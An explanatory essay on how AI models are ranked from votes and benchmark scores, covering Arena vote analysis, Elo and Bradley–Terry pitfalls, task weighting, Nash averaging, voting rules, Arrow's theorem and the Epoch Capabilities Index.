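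They report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, meaning that an opposing vote on the same two models offsets them. (Their abstract puts the share at nearly two-thirds.) But voters with the same preferences can still cast opposing votes. If A beats B by 60 votes to 40, 80 of the 100 votes cancel, even if all the voters have the same preferences and A writes the better answer to 60% of the prompts. The share that cancels is twice the loser's share, so contests that end 64 to 36 would produce 72%. A gap of 100 Elo points predicts a 64 to 36 split, and gaps of that size are common in a pooled ranking that runs from 867 to 1,144.

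Some votes also cancel out because there is nothing to judge. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found more than 1,000 prompts in the same release of Arena votes that were only greetings, such as "hi there", and users still picked a winner 79% of the time.

The claim that Arena's top 50 models are "statistically indistinguishable" is wrong. It relies on a 53% win probability for a 50-point gap, but that figure mistakenly uses base e instead of base 10 and should be 57%. The conversion table in the paper's appendix has the same error, listing 73% instead of 91% for a 400-point gap. The rest of the paper seems to use base 10, because it reports that the pooled ranking gives the winner at least a 70% chance in about a tenth of votes. With base e, even the widest gap in that ranking would predict only 67%.

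The 50-point gap also comes from Arena's website in May 2026, not from the votes that the researchers analysed. In their own pooled ranking, first and fiftieth place are 268 points apart, so the leader should win 82% of the time. Whether two models can be distinguished also depends on the number of votes, not just the gap. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the company's ranking software, includes a fit to the same release of votes. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads with 1,124 points (95% interval 1,118 to 1,131), and the tenth model has 1,061 (1,055 to 1,067). The leader should win only 59% of votes between the two, but there is little doubt that its pooled rating is higher.

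The language rankings have a different problem, which is that many groups are small. Connecting 52 models takes at least 51 pairings, so a group of 50 votes can't link them all. Moondra and colleagues give an example from Italian creative writing, where Llama 4 Maverick beat GPT-4.1 mini and o3 beat an Amazon model. No vote compared a model from one pair with a model from the other, but the fit still ranked all four. Small groups also produce extreme ratings. If a model wins its only vote, raising its rating always improves the fit, so there is no best finite value. They report that grouping by language widens the spread of scores by two orders of magnitude. A hundred times the pooled spread of 277 points would mean odds of about 10^69 to one, which can't reflect a real preference.

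The random groups are a check on this. Their members share no language or taste, so any extra spread in their ratings, compared with the pooled ones, must come from the small number of votes. Their spreads were much narrower than those of the language groups, which suggests that language makes a real difference. But this control is fair only if the random groups are as small as the language groups. Group size also affects the comparison between language and task. The ten overlapping task categories share the whole dataset, so each has many votes, while many of the 116 languages have few. Part of the apparent effect of language could therefore be an effect of group size.

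Predicting new votes would be a better test. Moondra and colleagues scored each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it. This favours small groups, because a ranking with 51 free numbers can match 50 votes almost perfectly. If a ranking fitted to some of the Arabic votes predicted the other Arabic votes better than the pooled ranking did, that would show a stable difference.

Jung and colleagues found clearer evidence that tasks matter. They sorted the prompts into 53 topics, ranked the models by win rate within each topic, and compared these rankings with the overall one. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for applied engineering and for home maintenance, 0.76 for simple factual questions, 0.70 for building web pages and 0.60 for data processing. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. The Chinese model MiniMax-M1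 was 19th overall and first in maths.

Small samples also lower these correlations, but they can't explain MiniMax-M1's 138 wins and 30 losses in maths. Its win rate there was more than eight standard errors from its win rate on other topics, a gap too large to be luck even among thousands of combinations of model and topic. The topics may reveal more variation than Arena's task categories because they are narrower. Several of Arena's categories, such as "complexity" and "specificity", describe the kind of demand a prompt makes rather than its subject.

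### Rankings for individual users

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) used an older set of Arena votes on 20 models. They fitted a separate ranking for each of the 115 users, out of 13,383, who had cast at least 25 votes. They then measured how well each user's ranking correlated with the overall one, counting only models that the user had tried. The average correlation was 0.43 for Elo ratings and 0.04 for Bradley–Terry ratings. The researchers conclude that a global ranking is a poor guide for most people.

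Both methods estimate the same quantity, and here they used the same votes, so people's tastes can't explain such a large difference. Greater noise in the Bradley–Terry ratings is a more likely explanation than the one Gârbacea and colleagues suggest, which is that Bradley–Terry picks up individual preferences that Elo averages away. In their Elo calculation, every model starts at the same rating and one vote moves it by at most 32 points, so a few odd results can't change it much. A Bradley–Terry fit has neither constraint and can put a model that lost its only two votes at the bottom of the ranking.

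Even the Elo figure may be mostly noise. Users had an average of 59 different queries each, so a typical model appeared in about six of a person's comparisons. With six votes, the observed share of wins is typically off by about 20 percentage points. But a model rated 100 points above its opponents should win 64% of the time, only 14 points above even. If the models' true ratings had a standard deviation of 100 points and everyone had identical preferences, then by a rough calculation a ranking from 59 votes would still correlate with the true one at only about 0.55, and a ranking from 25 votes at about 0.4. The researchers tested whether their correlations differed from zero, but to detect disagreement they needed to compare them with the correlations that identical users would produce. Their users may well disagree, but there are too few votes per person to show it.

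They also trained a neural network to predict people's ratings from the topics and style of their prompts. For Elo ratings, its error was 35% lower than that of a guess based on the average user, and for Bradley–Terry ratings it was 12% lower. But the test covered only 18 people, and the researchers had chosen the network's design by its error on those same 18, so the improvement is probably overstated.

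### Different tasks or different voters

Two groups of votes can produce different rankings because models' strengths vary by task or because voters want different things. The formula for a pooled win rate is the same in both cases, with groups of voters replacing kinds of task in the second, but the two cases need different remedies.

*Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the task stays fixed. Answer A to a coding question is correct but terse, and answer B is polished but has a fatal bug. An expert programmer prefers A 62% of the time, while two general-purpose judges each prefer it only 15% of the time. If all three judge equally often, A wins 31% of the pooled votes, and more votes only make B's lead look more certain. Averaging log-odds still puts B ahead, and so does splitting the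 votes by task, since there is only one. B's lead is an error if the rating is meant to measure which code works, but not if it is meant to measure what the panel likes.

Differences between languages could be of either kind. Arabic speakers may have distinct tastes, or Grok 4 may have written poor Arabic. Moondra and colleagues describe these differences as differences of opinion, but their data don't identify voters, and they acknowledge that they can't tell disagreement between users from inconsistency in one user's votes. Arena's visitors also choose their own prompts, so programmers' tastes and models' programming skills affect the same votes. To separate taste from skill, researchers would need several people to judge the same answers, or the same people to judge many tasks.

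An opposing vote is easier to explain when the prompt has a right answer. Jung and colleagues used two language models to check the answers to more than 2,000 maths problems. When only one of the two answers was correct, users chose it 74% of the time, so about a quarter of these votes were mistakes or rewarded something other than correctness. Political and historical disputes had no such standard. In 81 votes between a balanced answer and one that took a side, the one that took a side won 54% of the time, which is too close to even to show a general preference.

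Yu and colleagues propose a model that gives each judge their own ratings, combining a ranking that all the judges share, a number for how strongly the judge follows it, and a few patterns of disagreement. They tested it on simulated judges, six of whom were reliable only on maths and three only on coding, without telling the model which comparisons belonged to which subject. It recovered the correct ranking in 48 of 50 runs, while an ordinary pooled fit never did. On real comparisons from Arena, it predicted 65% of hidden results correctly, against 58% for the pooled fit. But the method needs many judgments from each judge, and most Arena visitors cast only a few votes.

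### Category ratings and task terms

The simplest way to handle differences between tasks is to fit a separate rating for each category, as Arena does for its occupational leaderboards. A model's coding rating then doesn't depend on how many visitors ask for poems. But coding is still a mixture of smaller tasks, and each category has fewer votes than the whole.

Separate ratings are also hard to compare with each other, because each category has its own arbitrary zero point. Arena used to set this point by giving one model, Mixtral 8x7B, a rating of 1,114 in every category. *POLYRATING* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) shows that this made almost every other model look better in Chinese than it did overall, because Mixtral was relatively weak in Chinese.

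They propose fitting all the tasks together:

rating of a model on a task = base rating + adjustment for that model on that task.

The fit includes a penalty that grows with the square of each adjustment. When a task has few votes, the penalty keeps each model's rating on that task close to its base rating. As votes accumulate, they outweigh the penalty. The penalty also fixes the zero point for each task's adjustments, because adding 40 points to every model's coding adjustment wouldn't change any prediction but would increase the penalty. The table shows how many points five models gain or lose in each language under the two methods.

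| Model | Chinese, separate fits | Chinese, Polyrating | English, separate fits | English, Polyrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +52 | −3 | −19 | −13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +45 | −19 | −23 | −29 |
| Yi Large | +84 | +37 | −19 | −4 |
| Llama 3 70B | −32 | −51 | +22 | +67 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0 | −37 | 0 | +25 |

The Polyrating results make more sense. Yi Large, which its developers built for both Chinese and English, is the only one of the five models that gains in Chinese, and Llama 3, which Meta trained mainly for English, gains most in English. These are differences in the models' skills, so they support treating at least part of the language effect on Arena as a task effect.

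Dekoninck and colleagues also tested their method on held-out votes. For a new task with 10,000 votes, it needed 58% fewer votes than a separate fit to reach the same accuracy on Chinese prompts, 38% fewer on coding and 77% fewer on hard prompts. Votes on other tasks could not help this much if the tasks had little in common, so this is good evidence that a shared rating captures something real. The adjustments also support this, since most in the full table are smaller than 40 points, while the five models' base ratings span 183 points.

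Task terms adjust a model's rating relative to the other models, so if every model were good at translation and bad at chemistry, the ratings would not show it. Dekoninck and colleagues note that any rating system based only on preferences has this limit. Anyone who combines the task ratings into one number still has to choose how much each task counts.

### Adjusting for style

Polyrating can also include style terms like those in Arena's regression, which are the same for every model. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that differences in length were worth 41 points on average in human votes, at a time when first and tenth place on Arena were 50 points apart. More readable answers gained about 11 points and more positive ones about 8, while more formal ones lost about 15. Language models acting as judges favoured length even more, at 48 points, and gave 38 points to an answer for its position,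 compared with 3 points from humans. Arena's researchers extended their own style adjustment to emotional tone in Chen, Chiang and colleagues' *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

A style-adjusted rating estimates which model would win if both answers had the same length and format. This is useful if style distracts voters from quality, but less so if an answer is longer because it explains more. The adjustment also leaves the task mixture unchanged, and a single length term is an average over tasks and voters. Among maths problems that both models had answered correctly, Jung and colleagues labelled 50% of the winning answers as concise and 48% as elaborated. A term that rewards or penalizes length by the same amount everywhere can't describe both preferences.

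### Publishing several rankings

Moondra and colleagues propose replacing the pooled ranking with a small set of rankings. A ranking covers a vote if it gives the winner at least a chosen probability of winning, such as 65%. A simple algorithm picks the ranking that covers the most votes, then the one that covers the most of the remaining votes, and so on. At the 65% level, five rankings covered 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the pooled ranking.

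A vote counts as covered if any one of the five rankings favours the winner, and nobody has to know in advance which one to consult, so higher coverage doesn't necessarily mean better prediction. Two rankings in exactly opposite orders, each with wide gaps between models, would cover every vote without predicting any. The five that the algorithm chose were for Thai, creative prompts in Dutch, maths in Japanese, coding in Arabic and specialist knowledge in Romanian. Most Arena users probably don't fall into those five groups. It is more likely that these rankings have wide gaps because they come from relatively few votes, and that they happen to differ in ways that increase coverage.

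Choosing a small set of models is more promising, because a company can offer its users several models and let them pick. A model covers a vote if it has an estimated 80% chance of being at least as good as the answer that won. The top six models in the pooled ranking covered 21% of votes, while six chosen to complement each other covered 39%. The exact figures are doubtful because they rely on the same noisy rankings. Part of the difference arises because three of the pooled ranking's top six were versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and someone who dislikes one will probably dislike the other two.

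## Weights and duplicates: which tasks count, and how much

Every overall score depends on a choice of weights. If every task has the same weight, an ability counts in proportion to the number of tasks that test it, regardless of how important it is. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) gives an example from a suite of 12 benchmarks. Two test pointing and one tests spatial reasoning from video, so pointing counts twice as much in a plain average.

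Tasks within a single benchmark can overlap too. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) analyses how 16 AI systems did on each of 52 benchmarks. On HumanEvalFix, a set of 164 bug-fixing tasks, one dimension accounts for 86% of the variation in results. Adding another hundred tasks like these would give bug-fixing more weight in an average over all tasks but add little new information.

### Invariance to duplicates

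Balduzzi and colleagues propose testing scoring methods for invariance, meaning that adding a copy of a model or task should not change any existing score. Plain averages fail this test. In the paper's example, adding a fourth task nearly identical to the third reverses the order of three models.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average | Near-copy of task 3 | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
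| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 86 | 77 | 84 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 |
| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 84 | 98 | 88 |

Adding copies of one model can distort Elo predictions about other models. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. If every pair plays equally often, fitted ratings give A a 78% chance against C. With ten copies of B in the pool, that prediction drops to about 63%, although A still beats C 90% of the time. Each copy adds games against B, so the games between A and C have less influence on the fit. As the number of copies grows, the prediction approaches 57%, the probability obtained by adding the log-odds of the other two results.

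Copies can also change the ranking. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time, so all three have equal ratings. According to Balduzzi and colleagues, adding a second C raises B's rating by 63 points and lowers A's by the same amount, because B now has two opponents that it usually beats and A has two that it usually loses to. A developer could raise a model's rating by entering several versions of a weaker model that it beats.

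Adding copies of a model does no harm when results are additive. Arena's votes are nearly additive, so extra copies of models probably have little effect on its ratings. Extra copies of prompts are a bigger danger because they change the mix of tasks.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues' solution, which they call Nash averaging, is to derive the weights from a two-player game. One player picks a model and wants a high score, and the other picks a task and wants a low one. Both may randomize, for example by picking one option 60% of the time. Their choices form a Nash equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own. At equilibrium, the probability that the second player picks a task becomes that task's weight, and a model's score is its weighted average across the tasks.

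For the original three tasks in the table, the equilibrium puts 70% of the weight on task 1, 30% on task 3 and none on task 2. With these weights, A and C tie at 85.06 points and B scores 85. The first player picks A 61% of the time and C 39%. Against that mix, task 2 would give an expected score of 85.5, so the second player has no reason to choose it. Adding the near-copy of task 3 changes nothing, because the equilibrium gives the copy no weight.

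An exact copy would create many equilibria, since the second player could split the 30% between the two versions in any way. Balduzzi and colleagues choose the equilibrium with the highest entropy, which spreads the probabilities most evenly, and prove that only one such equilibrium exists. Here it gives each version 15%, and the models' scores stay the same.

The method also works without tasks. Both players then pick models, and the payoff is the log-odds that one model beats the other. In the example with ten copies of B, A is favored against every other model, so it gets all the weight. B and C are scored by their log-odds against A, which are −0.2 and −2.2 however many copies of B there are. But the difference between those scores no longer gives B's log-odds against C. It would imply that B has an 88% chance of winning, and the true chance is 52%.

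Scores can also jump when the results barely change. Suppose A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and A and C are almost even. If C has the slightest edge over A, the three models form a cycle and all score zero. If A has the slightest edge over C, all the weight moves to A, and B's score drops to −1.5. When a leaderboard's top models are nearly equal, an edge that small would often be due to chance.

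### Weights that nobody chose

Lanctot and colleagues object that Nash averaging discards most of the evidence. When they applied it to eight game-playing programs on 54 Atari games, only four games got any weight. After they added a human player and a program that moved at random, four games again got all the weight, but only Breakout was in both sets. On AgentBench, which tests language models on eight kinds of task, two tasks got all the weight. Web shopping, the only task on which GPT-4 did not come first, got 87%, and GPT-4 therefore tied with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

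These weights come from an opponent looking for weaknesses and aren't based on anyone's needs. A company that writes software may want coding to count double. The simplest way to do that is to include coding twice, but the method ignores duplicate tasks. A regulator worried about one dangerous skill needs it to count even if the equilibrium gives it no weight. Balduzzi and colleagues concede that their method takes control away from the user.

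Two papers from 2025 respond by changing the goal of the player who picks the tasks. *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with three players. The "king" and the "rebel" each pick a model, and the third player picks a prompt. The king gains when its model gives the better answer, and the rebel gains when the king loses. The third player gains when one answer is clearly better than the other, no matter which, so it gains nothing from a prompt that every model fails. To stop the king and the rebel from settling on the same model, the rebel gets the lowest payoff whenever it picks the king's model.

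A model's rating is the amount the king, one of the game's three players, would gain or lose by switching to it from the equilibrium. At an equilibrium nobody can gain by switching, so the best possible rating is zero. Three-player games can have many equilibria, and the method selects one using a version of entropy that counts identical options as one.

They tested the method on 17 language models and 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro judging the answers. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. After 250 copies, the model had fallen well down the Elo ranking, but it was still first in the equilibrium ranking after 500. Its first place means little because it was judging its own answers, but the stability of the ranking doesn't depend on who judges. However, if 250 people really want help with the same problem, their prompts may look just like copies added to lower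 a model's rating, and the method will discount them too.

Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, avoid selecting an equilibrium. They consider every way of choosing two models and a task together, possibly at random, that leaves no player better off committing in advance to one fixed choice. This condition is looser than a Nash equilibrium and much easier to compute. For each option, they calculate how much a player would gain on average by always choosing it. They make the largest of these gains as small as possible, fix the ratings of the options that reach that limit, and repeat for the rest. The final gains are the ratings, and they are unique even though several joint choices can produce them. Adding a copy of a model or task only repeats an existing constraint, so the ratings stay the same.

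On the 18 tasks of LiveBench, a general benchmark for language models, four models tied for first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stood out on a coding task, Gemini 1.5 Pro on summarizing and GPT-4o on a word-grouping puzzle, while Llama 3.1 405B did best in a mixed category. Marris and colleagues consider the tie sensible, because ranking models with different strengths requires an assumption about which strengths matter.

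The new games remove the preference for hard tasks, but they still don't measure how important a task is. If all the leading models did equally well on a test of dangerous chemistry, the test would get no weight because it would not separate them, even though a regulator might need to know how well they did.

A less drastic option is to weight tasks by how similar they are. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) points out that guarantees about exact copies can fail when a copy differs slightly. It proposes weighting tasks by their distance from one another, so that close neighbours share weight. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) extends this approach to any measure of distance and requires every task to get some weight. But someone still has to decide what makes two tasks similar, and similar tasks may not matter equally.

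### When developers aim at the rating

Weights matter more once developers start building models to score well. Liu and colleagues simulated a leaderboard on which each new model had to take first place. Every model had a level in each of several unrelated skills, and every prompt called on those skills in fixed proportions. When new models had to maximize their Elo ratings, their skills became less varied over time, as developers kept improving the skill most common in the initial prompts.

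If coding makes up 40% of what the prompts require and three other skills make up 20% each, one unit of improvement in coding raises a model's average advantage by 0.4, while the same improvement in another skill raises it by 0.2. Specialization increased when the simulation also added prompts that separated the models well, because these prompts tended to test the skill on which models already differed most. When new models had to maximize their equilibrium ratings instead, the focus moved from one skill to another and variety lasted.

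This simulation exaggerates the effect because improvement never gets harder, whereas real developers eventually run out of easy gains in coding and turn to something else. Specialization also isn't a failure if the prompts reflect what people need. But the simulation does show that developers have an incentive to specialize, and that choosing prompts because they separate models can strengthen it.

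*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied how developers used Arena between January 2024 and April 2025 and found that Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions and keeping the best raised the score by about 100 points.

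Luck alone would not produce a 100-point gain. A rating based on 1,000 votes has a standard error of about 11 points, so if ten versions were identical, the highest rating would be about 17 points too high on average. That is still more than twice the 7-point lead at the top of Arena in November 2026. For the gain to reach 100 points, the versions would have to differ in quality, with a standard deviation of about 65 points. Choosing the best one is then partly ordinary product development, as long as the company releases the version it tested, but Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that it would.

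They also estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 30%. To test how much such data help, they trained a model on datasets with different shares of Arena data. Increasing the share from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. ArenaHard takes its prompts from Arena, so the gain shows that a developer can adapt a model to Arena's mix of tasks, but it doesn't show that the model became better at everything.

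The paper discloses that many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had submitted its own models to Arena and complained about how rarely they appeared. The researchers recommend that Arena publish every result, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once.

### Tasks as voters

Lanctot and colleagues prefer to let the evaluator choose the weights. They treat each task as a voter that ranks the models, and they combine the rankings with a voting rule. Only the models' order on each task matters, so they can combine tasks scored in seconds with tasks scored in points. An evaluator who cares more about one task can give it more votes.

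The Borda count gives a model one point for every model it beats on each task and adds up the points. Under Condorcet methods, a model wins if it beats each of the others on more than half of the tasks. The methods differ in what they do when there is no such model. Copeland's rule, for example, counts how many opponents each model beats on a majority of tasks.

| Rule | Always picks a model that beats all others by majority | Resists copies of models | If two sets of tasks share a winner, so does the combined set |
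|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | No | No | Yes |
| Copeland | Yes | No | No |
| Ranked pairs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximal lotteries | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No rule that names a definite winner can have the properties in both the first and the last column. Maximal lotteries avoid this limit by assigning each model a probability. *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (Marris, Lanctot and colleagues, 2022) identifies this rule as the original form of Nash averaging, which voting theorists had discovered decades earlier. The voting version uses the margin of votes between two models as the payoff.

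On AgentBench, GPT-4 beat every other model on a majority of tasks and came first under all nine voting rules that Lanctot and colleagues tried. This result is more believable than GPT-4's tie with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Lanctot and colleagues also ranked human players of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, using about 28,000 games, and tested the rankings on 3,000 others. Copeland's rule predicted players' finishing order better than Elo did, and the Borda count predicted it worse than Elo.

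Voting does not protect against duplicate tasks. With the three original tasks in the table above, A wins under both Borda and Copeland. When the near-copy of task 3 is added, each model has four Borda points and wins two of the four tasks against each rival, so all three tie under both rules. Liu and colleagues consider this a serious weakness on a platform where anyone can submit prompts. Lanctot and colleagues allow it deliberately, because a rule that ignored repeated votes would also ignore the evaluator's weights.

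### Proportional leaderboards

Most voting rules produce one ranking meant to suit the electorate as a whole. Haghtalab and colleagues want the top of a leaderboard to include a good model for each large group of users. They call the top k models stable if, for any model outside the top k, at most 1/k of users prefer it to all k. In their example with two opposed groups of users, the Bradley–Terry top three are not stable because more than a third of users (the 40% who like those models least) prefer the same outside model to all three.

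Haghtalab and colleagues build a ranking in rounds. Their method finds a small set of models that serves many users well, sets those users aside, and then looks for models that suit the rest. They tested it on users simulated from real Arena votes on 20 models, with a cluster of similar tastes for each of 20 kinds of prompt. When tastes within a cluster were very similar, the Bradley–Terry top four and top five were both unstable. With more variety, only the top five was unstable, and with a great deal of variety, the Bradley–Terry rankings were stable at every length. The new method's rankings were always stable at every length.

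The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. It ensures only that at most about 64/k of users prefer the same outside model to the whole top k, which rules nothing out until k exceeds 64. The method also needs to choose which models each person compares, and the number of comparisons per person grows with k, while most Arena visitors cast only a few votes. A proportional ranking also measures something different from a rating. A model can come third because a neglected minority loves it, so its position doesn't show that it would beat the fourth-place model.

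### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Majority voting can produce cycles, just as pooling can. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HELM MMLU, a benchmark that records the accuracy, speed and length of models' answers in 57 subjects. In formal logic, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and length. The paper reports cycles in 51 of the subjects, found by searching through sets of three measures.

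The Borda count never produces a cycle, but adding a model can change the order of two others. In world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 until the researchers added Llama 2, the least accurate model. Llama 2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude's speed rank but not GPT-3.5's, and Claude fell below GPT-3.5 overall. The researchers found such reversals in 44 subjects. Arena's ratings share this weakness because, according to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), a Bradley–Terry fit ranks models in the same order as the Borda count when every pair meets equally often.

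In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule avoids every problem of this kind. For benchmarks, his theorem says that with at least three models and two tasks, no rule that uses only the tasks' rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It accepts every possible combination of rankings.
- It always returns a complete ranking without cycles.
- If every task ranks A above B, so does the result.
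- The order of A and B in the result depends only on how each task orders A and B.
- No single task always decides the result.

The theorem does not imply that every set of results leads to trouble, and Gordienko and colleagues point out that real benchmarks don't produce every possible combination of rankings. For example, majority voting works well if the models can be placed on a line so that each measure ranks one model first and the others lower the further they are from it. This condition held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tested.

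The theorem also doesn't apply to averages of comparable scores, because they use the scores themselves, not just the rankings. Suppose A scores 90 and 50 on two tasks and B scores 80 and 55. A has the higher average, 70 against 67.5. If B improves to 89 and 70, the order on each task stays the same, but B now has the higher average, 79.5. This change violates Arrow's fourth condition. An average meets the other four conditions as long as more than one task has a positive weight. It also avoids the problem with Llama 2, because adding a third model doesn't change A's or B's average.

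This solution requires a point to be worth the same on every task. If a task is scored by time, recording it in milliseconds instead of seconds multiplies the task's weight by a thousand. Rescaling the scores can make the rating depend on other models again. Balduzzi and colleagues scale each Atari game's scores by the lowest and highest in the group, and AgentBench divides each task's scores by the average score on that task. In both cases, adding one very strong or very weak model can change the tasks' weights and reverse the order of two models whose own results have not changed.

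## Common scales for models and benchmarks, and whether their units are equal

Averaging benchmark scores treats a percentage point as equal on every benchmark and requires a score for every model on every benchmark. Language model scores rarely meet either condition, because ten points are easy to gain on some tests and hard on others, and developers stop running old tests once every new model scores close to 100%. Item response theory, a family of methods from educational testing, handles both problems by estimating test-takers' abilities and the tests' difficulties together. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies it to AI models and benchmarks.

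### From scores to capabilities

Epoch AI gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (C − D))).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a benchmark as the opponent and a slope added. The log-odds of the expected score are slope × (C − D), where C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, so a model should score 50% when the two are equal. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 130 has log-odds of −1 and should score 27%, a model at 150 has log-odds of 1 and should score 73%, and a model at 170 should score 95%. The step from 130 to 150 adds 46 percentage points and the step from 150 to 170 adds only 22, although both are 20 points on the index.

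The slope measures how sharply a benchmark separates models whose capability is near its difficulty. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4. The last row of the table is calculated from the formula.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
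| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | 35 | 13 |
| Effect of 10 ECI points on the odds | × 2.2 | × 8.2 |

Slopes also affect how much each benchmark counts. *Position* (2025) points out that under item response theory, two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates. Suppose model X scores 70% on ARC-AGI and 40% on WeirdML, and model Y scores the reverse. Both average 55%. With the difficulties and slopes held fixed, a standard fit weights each score by its benchmark's slope, which puts X at about 148 and Y at about 145. ARC-AGI counts for more because it separates models more sharply, whether or not it is more important.

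Duplicate benchmarks also remain a problem. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight.

### Fitting everything at once

The capabilities, difficulties and slopes are all unknown, so a computer searches for the values that together best reproduce the observed scores. Ho and colleagues began with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and minimized the squared prediction errors. In 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method, which estimates a range of plausible values for each unknown instead of a single best one. A model's published score is the mean of its range, and it comes with a 90% interval. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry justifies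 the change on the grounds that it estimates uncertainty better and allows direct comparisons between models. The fit uses no information about release dates, developers or computing power.

Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about capability. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, one percentage point corresponds to 0.4 ECI points when a model scores about 50%, and to 2.1 ECI points when it scores about 95%. The same problem affects new and very hard benchmarks, where almost every model scores close to zero. Ho and colleagues think this caused their fit to overestimate the difficulty of the newest ones.

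As with ratings, the zero point and the unit are conventions. Doubling every capability and difficulty and halving the slopes, for example, changes no expected score. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes such scales generally as having "no intrinsic origin or unit". Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two scores therefore have no margin of error, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

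Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index with 174 points, ahead of the previous record of 169, set by GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 11 November 2026). The score gap produced by a five-point lead depends on the benchmark's difficulty. With a slope of 0.1, Fable 5.2 should score 60% and Astra 48% on a benchmark of difficulty 170, but 97% and 95% on one of difficulty 140.

The Bayesian method also gives Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. These probabilities measure confidence about which model is more capable, so more data should push them towards 0% or 100%, unlike an Arena win rate, which can stay at 72% however many votes come in.

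Because each fit uses all the data, a score can change after a model's release. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164. By 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*, had Fable 5.1 at 166, level with Gemini 4 Argon. Lee also scores maths and software engineering separately. A maths score of 170 means a model does as well on maths benchmarks as a model with a general score of 170 normally would. Astra scored 170 in maths but 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167, even though Lee gave Astra the higher general score.

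### Comparing models that never took the same test

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* presents the index as a way to compare models even when they share no benchmark. Suppose an old model was tested only on an easy benchmark and a new model only on a hard one, and that both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1. A model released between them scored 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one. Its log-odds are 2 and −2, so its capability is 20 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 20 points below the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore 40 points more difficult.

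If the old model scored 27% on the easy benchmark, it is rated 10 points below that benchmark's difficulty. If the new model scored 73% on the hard benchmark, it is rated 10 points above that benchmark's difficulty. Because the two difficulties are 40 points apart, the new model is 10 + 40 + 10 = 60 points ahead of the old one. Neither benchmark could have measured this gap alone, because the new model would score about 99% on the easy one and the old model about 1% on the hard one.

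This comparison depends entirely on two scores from one linking model. If its developer had trained it on questions like those in the hard benchmark and it had scored 27% there instead of 12%, the benchmark would look 10 points easier. Every model tested only on that benchmark would drop 10 points relative to the old model. Errors of this kind tend to cancel out when there are more linking models. Without any linking model, the old and new models would be two separate groups, and any distance between the groups would fit the data equally well. In practice, estimating each benchmark's slope also requires scores on it from several models of different capability.

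Real data show a pattern similar to this example. Ho and colleagues excluded models with three or fewer benchmark scores. When they relaxed this rule, most estimates hardly changed, but more models were rated much higher or lower than expected.

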